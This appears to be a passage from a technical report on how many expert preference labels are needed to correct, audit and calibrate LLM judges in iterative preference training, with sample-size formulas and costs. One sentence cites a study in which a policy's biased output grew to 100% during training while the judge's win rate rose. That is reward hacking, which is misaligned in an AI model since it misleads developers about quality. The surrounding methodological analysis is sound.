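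Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, turn this compromise into a method. They start with random labels, use them to estimate where the model is wrong, and then choose a point between random and uncertainty-based sampling. In its simplest form, the new probability of a label is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = (1-\rho)\,\pi_{\text{chosen}} + \rho\,\pi_{\text{random}}$$

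The constant ρ ranges from 0, for sampling only by uncertainty, to 1, for sampling only at random. The method picks the ρ with the smallest estimated variance, after allowing for error in the estimate. On opinion-survey data with a poorly trained model, sampling by uncertainty was less precise than random sampling, while the mixture was more precise than either. With more initial random labels, the method relied less on random sampling.

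Li, Zrnic and Candès used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. Because the model was overconfident, some texts had a tiny probability of being chosen, which made the estimates unstable. Combining confidence-based sampling with uniform sampling was essentially never worse than using either alone. They prove that this holds, but only for large samples and with a good estimate of the model's errors, which a few hundred labels may not provide.

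Splitting the expert labels evenly between random pairs and pairs with similar scores is a reasonable start, though there is little direct evidence for it in preference training. In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos' simulation, the best split they tried used random pairs for the first half of the comparisons and paired items with similar scores for the rest. With about 550 comparisons, however, this hybrid still ranked the items less accurately than a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs.

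The two kinds of labels also suit different schedules. Labels on chosen pairs mainly improve the training data, so Yang and colleagues' argument for labelling early applies to them. Random labels go out of date as the policy changes, so the developer needs new ones in every round. With 1,500 expert labels for three rounds, a developer could have experts label 250 random pairs in each round and use the other 750 labels on chosen pairs, with 400 in the first round, 250 in the second and 100 in the third. These numbers are only an illustration, since none of the experiments above tested such a schedule with real experts.

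## How many expert labels are needed, and how reliable they must be

The number of expert labels a developer needs depends on what the labels are for. Detecting drift in a judge means measuring a change of a few percentage points, which can take more than a thousand labels a round. Finding a large bias that the developer already suspects can take fifty. Both numbers rise quickly if the experts make mistakes.

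### Measuring drift with an audit set

An audit set is a random sample of the current round's pairs that experts label and the developer keeps out of all training and fitting. Its simplest use is to measure how often judge and experts agree. If the true agreement rate is A, pinning it down to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,A(1-A)}{d^2}$$

labels. For an agreement of 75%, that is about 290 labels for a margin of 5 points and 1,800 for a margin of 2.

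Comparing two rounds takes more labels, because chance affects both measurements. If agreement falls from A₁ to A₂, each round needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[A_1(1-A_1)+A_2(1-A_2)\big]}{(A_1-A_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall.

| Fall in agreement | Fresh expert labels in each round |
|---|---|
| 75% to 72% | 3,400 |
| 75% to 70% | 1,250 |
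| 75% to 65% | 330 |
| 75% to 60% | 150 |

With 250 labels a round, a developer would detect a five-point fall only about one time in four. Testing only for a fall, rather than for a change in either direction, reduces the number of labels needed from 1,250 to about 980.

Testing whether the judge itself has become worse takes far fewer expert labels. The developer has last round's judge and this round's judge label the same new pairs, and sends the experts only the pairs on which the two differ. Where the judges agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those pairs cannot affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the judges differ on 10% of pairs and the older one is right on three quarters of these. The newer judge is then 5 points less accurate, and about 30 expert labels, drawn from about 300 pairs, will show this as reliably as 1,250 labels in each round. But the test misses errors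 that both judges make, and any fall in agreement with the experts that occurs because the policy now writes answers that are harder to judge.

High overall agreement can hide a bias. The judge in the first padding example favoured padded answers by 15 points, yet disagreed with the experts on only about 6% of all pairs. A developer who suspects padding can check only the pairs with one padded and one plain answer. This judge's mistakes on those pairs all favour the padded answer, so about 50 of them would reveal the bias four times out of five. A random sample of 120 pairs would contain that many. However, checking ten traits this way at the usual 5% significance level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

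Win rates decided by a model are a poor substitute for these checks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that they estimate how often the judge prefers the policy's answers, which can differ from how often people do. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the comparisons that the policy should win and 70% of those it should lose. If the true win rate falls from 50% to 45%, the reported rate falls from 55% to 52.5%. If the judge's accuracy on the comparisons that the policy should lose also drops to 60%, the reported rate instead rises to 58%. Even a real improvement can come with a growing bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a biased kind of answer grew from 19% of a policy's output to 100% during preference training, and the win rate rose with it.

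### Tuning on the audit set

Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a correction, and every one produces a judge that agrees with experts 75% of the time. On 290 audit labels, each version's score has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score almost 80% by luck. The developer picks that version, records a false five-point improvement, and may later miss a real five-point fall. Versions of the same judge share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows each time the developer uses the same labels to make another choice.

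A developer should use part of the calibration set for tuning, which includes choosing the stopping round, the strength of a length penalty and the value of β. Once audit labels have influenced a choice, they belong to the calibration set, and the next measurement needs new audit labels.

The calibration pairs can also give a fair estimate of the uncorrected judge's agreement with experts, provided they are a fresh random sample and the judge has not trained on them. The corrected judge and the policy trained on its labels must be tested on separate data. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies. If experts have to label each policy's answers, using two policies doubles the number of expert labels the audit needs.

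### How far a judge stretches the expert labels

When expert labels serve to correct a judge's average, their value depends on the correlation r between the expert labels Y and the model labels f. With n calibration pairs and practically unlimited model labels, the corrected average with weight λ has the variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y-\lambda f) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\Big)$$

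This is smallest at λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), where it equals Var(Y)(1 − r²)/n. Expert labels alone would give Var(Y)/n. The n labels are therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

labels without a judge. The judge described earlier with 25% disagreement and a 14-point bias has r = 0.53, so 500 expert labels are worth about 695. At r = 0.8 they are worth about 1,390.

If experts and judge each prefer the first answer half the time, r is simply twice the agreement rate minus one:

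| Agreement | r | Worth of 500 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 521 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 667 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 980 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,389 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2,632 |

Most of the benefit comes at agreement rates that few judges reach. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reviews how studies report labeller reliability and lists results from Gurram, who compared automatic graders with people using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement with people was 0.567 for a single GPT-4o mini judge and 0.432 for a group of three models, compared with 0.835 between two people. When both labellers use each label equally often, κ equals r, so 500 expert labels combined with the best of these judges would be worth about 740 expert labels alone.

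The number of labels needed also depends on how strong the experts' preference is. If experts choose the padded answer in 45% of mixed pairs, an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below half requires about 780 expert labels without a judge, 560 with a judge at r = 0.53, and 280 with one at r = 0.8. If they choose it in only 30%, about 50 labels are enough without a judge. A few hundred labels can therefore correct a judge on clear preferences, but not on close ones.

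### The halving limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider yes-or-no labels on a random sample of cases. They prove that combining n expert labels with a judge's labels cannot give an unbiased estimate more precise than n/(1 − r²) expert labels alone would give, where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. They also show that r² is at most one half when the judge is no better than the model under evaluation, so such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

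Here, "no better" means that A, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict is right, is at most b, the share in which the evaluated model truly succeeds. The theorem also assumes that A is at least one half.

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, then in the most favourable case the judge catches all of the model's mistakes and errs only by marking correct answers wrong. Mistakes and false alarms then each make up 10% of all answers, so half of the answers the judge marks wrong are correct. A good model fails so seldom that even a fairly accurate judge produces as many false alarms as there are real failures. In this case r² = 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

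A judge can have high agreement with the correct labels even when it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge approves a random 90% of its answers, the judge's verdicts will be correct 82% of the time. The judge's approval rate will equal the model's success rate, but the correlation r between verdicts and correctness will be zero.

The theorem's condition rarely holds for preference pairs. When two answers from the same policy are in random order, experts prefer the first answer half the time, so b is 50% and only a judge at chance level would satisfy the condition. The limit for such pairs comes from the formula for n_eff instead. To save more than half the labels, a judge has to agree with the experts on more than 85% of pairs, and none of Yuan and colleagues' judges reached that level.

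Tests by Dorner and colleagues are consistent with this limit. On MT-Bench, where experts compared answers from six models, a GPT-4 judge's labels never doubled the value of the expert labels, though they came close for some models. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model, rising from a factor of two to four if it makes half as many.

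All of this concerns evaluation, where the developer needs an unbiased estimate of one average per model. In training, a policy can learn useful things from model labels that would not make any unbiased estimate more precise. But it also has to learn many preferences at once, and in Xia and colleagues' bound for Debiased DPO, the error grows with the flexibility of the policy. So n_eff is a reasonable guide to correcting one known bias, but not to how many labels a policy needs to learn a task.

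### Human labels at scale

Training experiments give only a rough range for the number of labels needed. Kim and colleagues achieved their gains starting from seed sets of 500 to 2,000 labels, all from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues used human labels for 6–7% of a dataset, or several thousand labels. A much larger project labelled a smaller share of its data.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used 26 million of them to train reward models. People took part only in the first stage, which ran for eight iterations:

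1. Annotators check a set of pairs and give them "gold" labels.
2. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models, and the researchers keep the version that is most accurate on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, they find up to eight similar pairs that nobody has checked. For pairs it gets right with little confidence, they find fewer.
4. Several language models label these new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Annotators add more gold labels, and the process repeats.

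This stage produced about a million pairs, including those labelled by language models, so people checked at most 2.5% of the 40 million pairs in the collection. In the second stage, the reward models and language models filtered the rest without human help. The number of human labels may still be far larger than the budgets discussed so far.

In an experiment on the first iteration, adding pairs that only language models had checked raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Placing similar gold pairs in the language models' prompts gained 0.9 points over plain model labelling, at almost no cost. A developer with few expert labels could easily copy this, but the gain relied on a gold set large enough to contain similar pairs.

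The way people labelled mattered even more. The same annotators worked under three sets of conditions:

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reward model before human labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and criteria for the pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of pairs, and the choice of subset alone changed results by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from quick labels may therefore be due to the subset, but the 3.2-point gain is much larger than that variation. An annotator who can look up a fact or run the code will catch mistakes that reading alone would miss, and many of the judge's confident mistakes are probably of this kind.

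Liu and colleagues used the gold set to choose between models and to find new training pairs, so it is not an audit set. They kept another human-labelled set for sanity checks and tested the final models on seven public benchmarks. The pairs came from a fixed collection, so the project does not show how many labels are needed when the policy generates new answers each round.

### New human labels in every round

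Labelling a fresh sample every round keeps the labels current, but it does not quickly undo a bias the policy has already learned. In the first padding example, with β = 1 and a reference policy replaced each round, two rounds of uncorrected model labels raise the share of padded answers from 30% to 49%. Switching to perfect expert labels then lowers the log-odds of padding by 0.201 a round, half the rate at which the model labels raised them, so the policy needs about four more rounds to return to 30%. Going back to the initial model and repeating the two rounds with corrected labels would be faster, but would discard whatever else the policy had learned.

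Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when unreliable people make many mistakes in both the example answers used for fine-tuning and the fresh preference labels collected later. In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for the person, writing the examples and labelling the pairs for a larger model on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following.

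Fine-tuning still worked fairly well, making the larger model more accurate than the small one it had learned from. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered accuracy. DPO did help on the mathematics problems when a perfect labeller replaced the small model. A small β worked best with perfect labels because it let the policy change a lot. With unreliable labels, only a narrow range of larger values gave any improvement, and these kept the policy too close to a starting model that had learned the small model's mistakes.

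Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the example answers:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts it has not seen.
3. Have the labeller compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace existing answers that lost, up to 15% of the examples in a round.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the revised examples.

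Each round starts again from the base model, so a mistake carries over to the next round only if it is still in the examples. The method beat DPO in all four simulated settings. Replacing examples without any comparisons made the model worse, so even unreliable labels were useful.

A further experiment used real crowd workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 new comparisons per method in each of two rounds and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO with a small β improved at first and then levelled off, while DPO with a large β improved slowly. Iterative label refinement did better than either in GPT-4o's evaluation. However, the researchers collected DPO comparisons at only one value of β and reused them for the others, so the runs at other values did not get fresh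 labels on their own answers.

The results looked most like the simulations with poor examples and reliable comparisons. The hurried workers apparently compared answers well enough, and the main problem was the examples they wrote. If a developer's starting model learned from weak examples, some expert comparisons may therefore be better used to improve those examples than for DPO. The case for this is much weaker with good examples and careful experts. The workers were not specialists, and two rounds are too few to show slow drift.

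### Mistakes in the expert labels

The calculations so far treat expert labels as correct. If experts mislabel a share e of pairs at random, a judge with true accuracy a will show an agreement of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e$$

If the experts mislabel 15% of pairs (e = 0.15), a judge that is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 78% of pairs, and a perfect judge will agree on 85%.

An error rate of 15% is realistic. *Measurement Without Validity* reports 72% to 77% agreement among the 40 contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues' early study of training from human feedback. If two labellers make errors independently at rate e, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of pairs, so those figures correspond to error rates of about 13% to 17%. This calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, although some reflect real differences in preference.

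Expert errors reduce the value of each label in two ways. Like a judge's random errors, they weaken the measured preferences, so at an expert error rate of e, a label is worth only (1 − 2e)² of a correct one, or 0.49 at e = 0.15. They also lower the correlation with the judge by a factor of 1 − 2e, from 0.8 to 0.56 for a judge that is right 90% of the time. Together, these effects reduce the value of the 500 labels from 1,390 to about 360. Expert errors also make drift harder to detect. A fall in the judge's true accuracy from 75% to 70% appears as a fall from 67.5% to 64%, and detecting it takes about 2,900 labels a round instead of 1,250.

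Improving label accuracy can therefore be more useful than collecting more labels. If a stricter protocol cut the error rate from 15% to 5%, each label would be worth 0.81 of a correct one instead of 0.49. That would justify spending up to 65% more time per pair, even before counting the better match with the judge.

Having three experts label every pair and taking the majority also reduces the error rate, from 15% to about 6%, but it uses labels inefficiently when the goal is to estimate an average. A budget of 500 labels then covers only 167 pairs, which are as informative as about 130 correct labels, while single labels on 500 pairs are as informative as 245. Part of the audit set still needs a second label, because the developer can't estimate the error rate e without one. Majority labels make sense for pairs whose individual labels matter, such as the examples in a judge's prompt.

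All of this assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent of the judge's. If both favour confident writing, they will often be wrong on the same pairs. With a judge that is wrong on 10% of pairs and experts who are wrong on 15%, agreement can range from 75%, if they are never wrong on the same pair, to 95%, if the experts make every mistake the judge makes. High agreement with hurried experts may therefore only mean that the judge makes the same mistakes they do.

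### Experts with different standards

Experts can also disagree without making mistakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health. After practising together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every answer from one to five on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

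Agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight qualities. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Ratings varied most for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where they differed from their average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficits.

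Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers 2 points for how clearly they stated the limits of an AI, and explained in an interview that an answer deserved a high rating only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough for an answer to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, and averaging the two ratings gives one that matches neither.

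These figures may overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree about preference pairs. A rater who is stricter than the others by the same amount on every answer lowers the intraclass correlation, but this strictness cancels out when that rater compares two answers. Some disagreement would remain, because the three psychiatrists related the qualities to each other differently. The correlation between ratings for empathy and for stating limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another. The study also chose psychiatrists with different specialities and approaches, and it did not train a model on their ratings. Experts can agree well when the question is narrower. In a check of whether test tasks for web agents were clearly specified, which *Measurement Without Validity* also lists, pairs of annotators reached a κ of 0.83.

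Extra labels from the same people do not remove differences of this kind. Suppose a developer wants the average preference of a whole profession for some trait, and individual experts' preferences vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. With k experts and n labels in all, the standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{k} + \frac{0.25}{n}}$$

Three experts with 500 labels between them give a standard error of 8.9 points. Ten times as many labels from the same three experts reduce it only to 8.7, while ten experts with 50 labels each reduce it to 5.2. If the developer treats the three experts' judgement as the standard, the first term, which covers variation between experts, disappears, but someone still has to decide what to do when the three disagree.

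Changing experts between rounds can look like drift. In the psychiatrists' study, the most lenient rater averaged 4.19 points and the strictest 3.64, so replacing the first with the second would have lowered the average by about half a point with no change in the models. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, notes that another group of evaluators would give different numbers, and that newer models become harder to compare once the original experts are no longer available. A developer should book the same experts for all rounds, or have new ones relabel some of the earlier pairs to measure the difference.

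The most informative experiment would be one in which specialists label a policy's new preference pairs over several rounds of training. The psychiatrists' study involved no training, and the crowd workers' experiment ran two rounds without specialists.

### Pricing a budget

Model labels are cheap. *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. The price of an expert label depends mostly on the expert's time. If we assume, for illustration, that a specialist costs $120 an hour and spends five minutes on each pair, each label costs $10, or 250 times as much as a model label.

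With these prices, three rounds might cost the following:

| Labels | Per round | Three rounds | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| Expert labels on random pairs, for calibration | 250 | 750 | 7,500 |
| Expert labels on chosen pairs | 250 on average | 750 | 7,500 |
| Audit set | 330 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Second expert on part of the audit set | 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
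| Total | | | 29,100 |

The audit set is large enough to detect a ten-point fall in agreement between rounds. For the uncorrected judge, the developer can also use the random calibration labels, which brings the total to 580 labels a round, enough to detect a fall of about 7.5 points. Detecting a five-point fall with the audit set alone would take 1,250 labels a round and cost 37,500 dollars, more than the combined cost of everything in the table.

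At the same prices, a judge is worth its cost for measurement only if r is high enough. With 500 expert labels and r = 0.53, adding 10,000 model labels for 400 dollars can replace up to 195 more expert labels, which would cost 1,950 dollars. At r = 0.2, the model labels save only about 210 dollars, so it would be better to spend the 400 dollars on 40 more expert labels.
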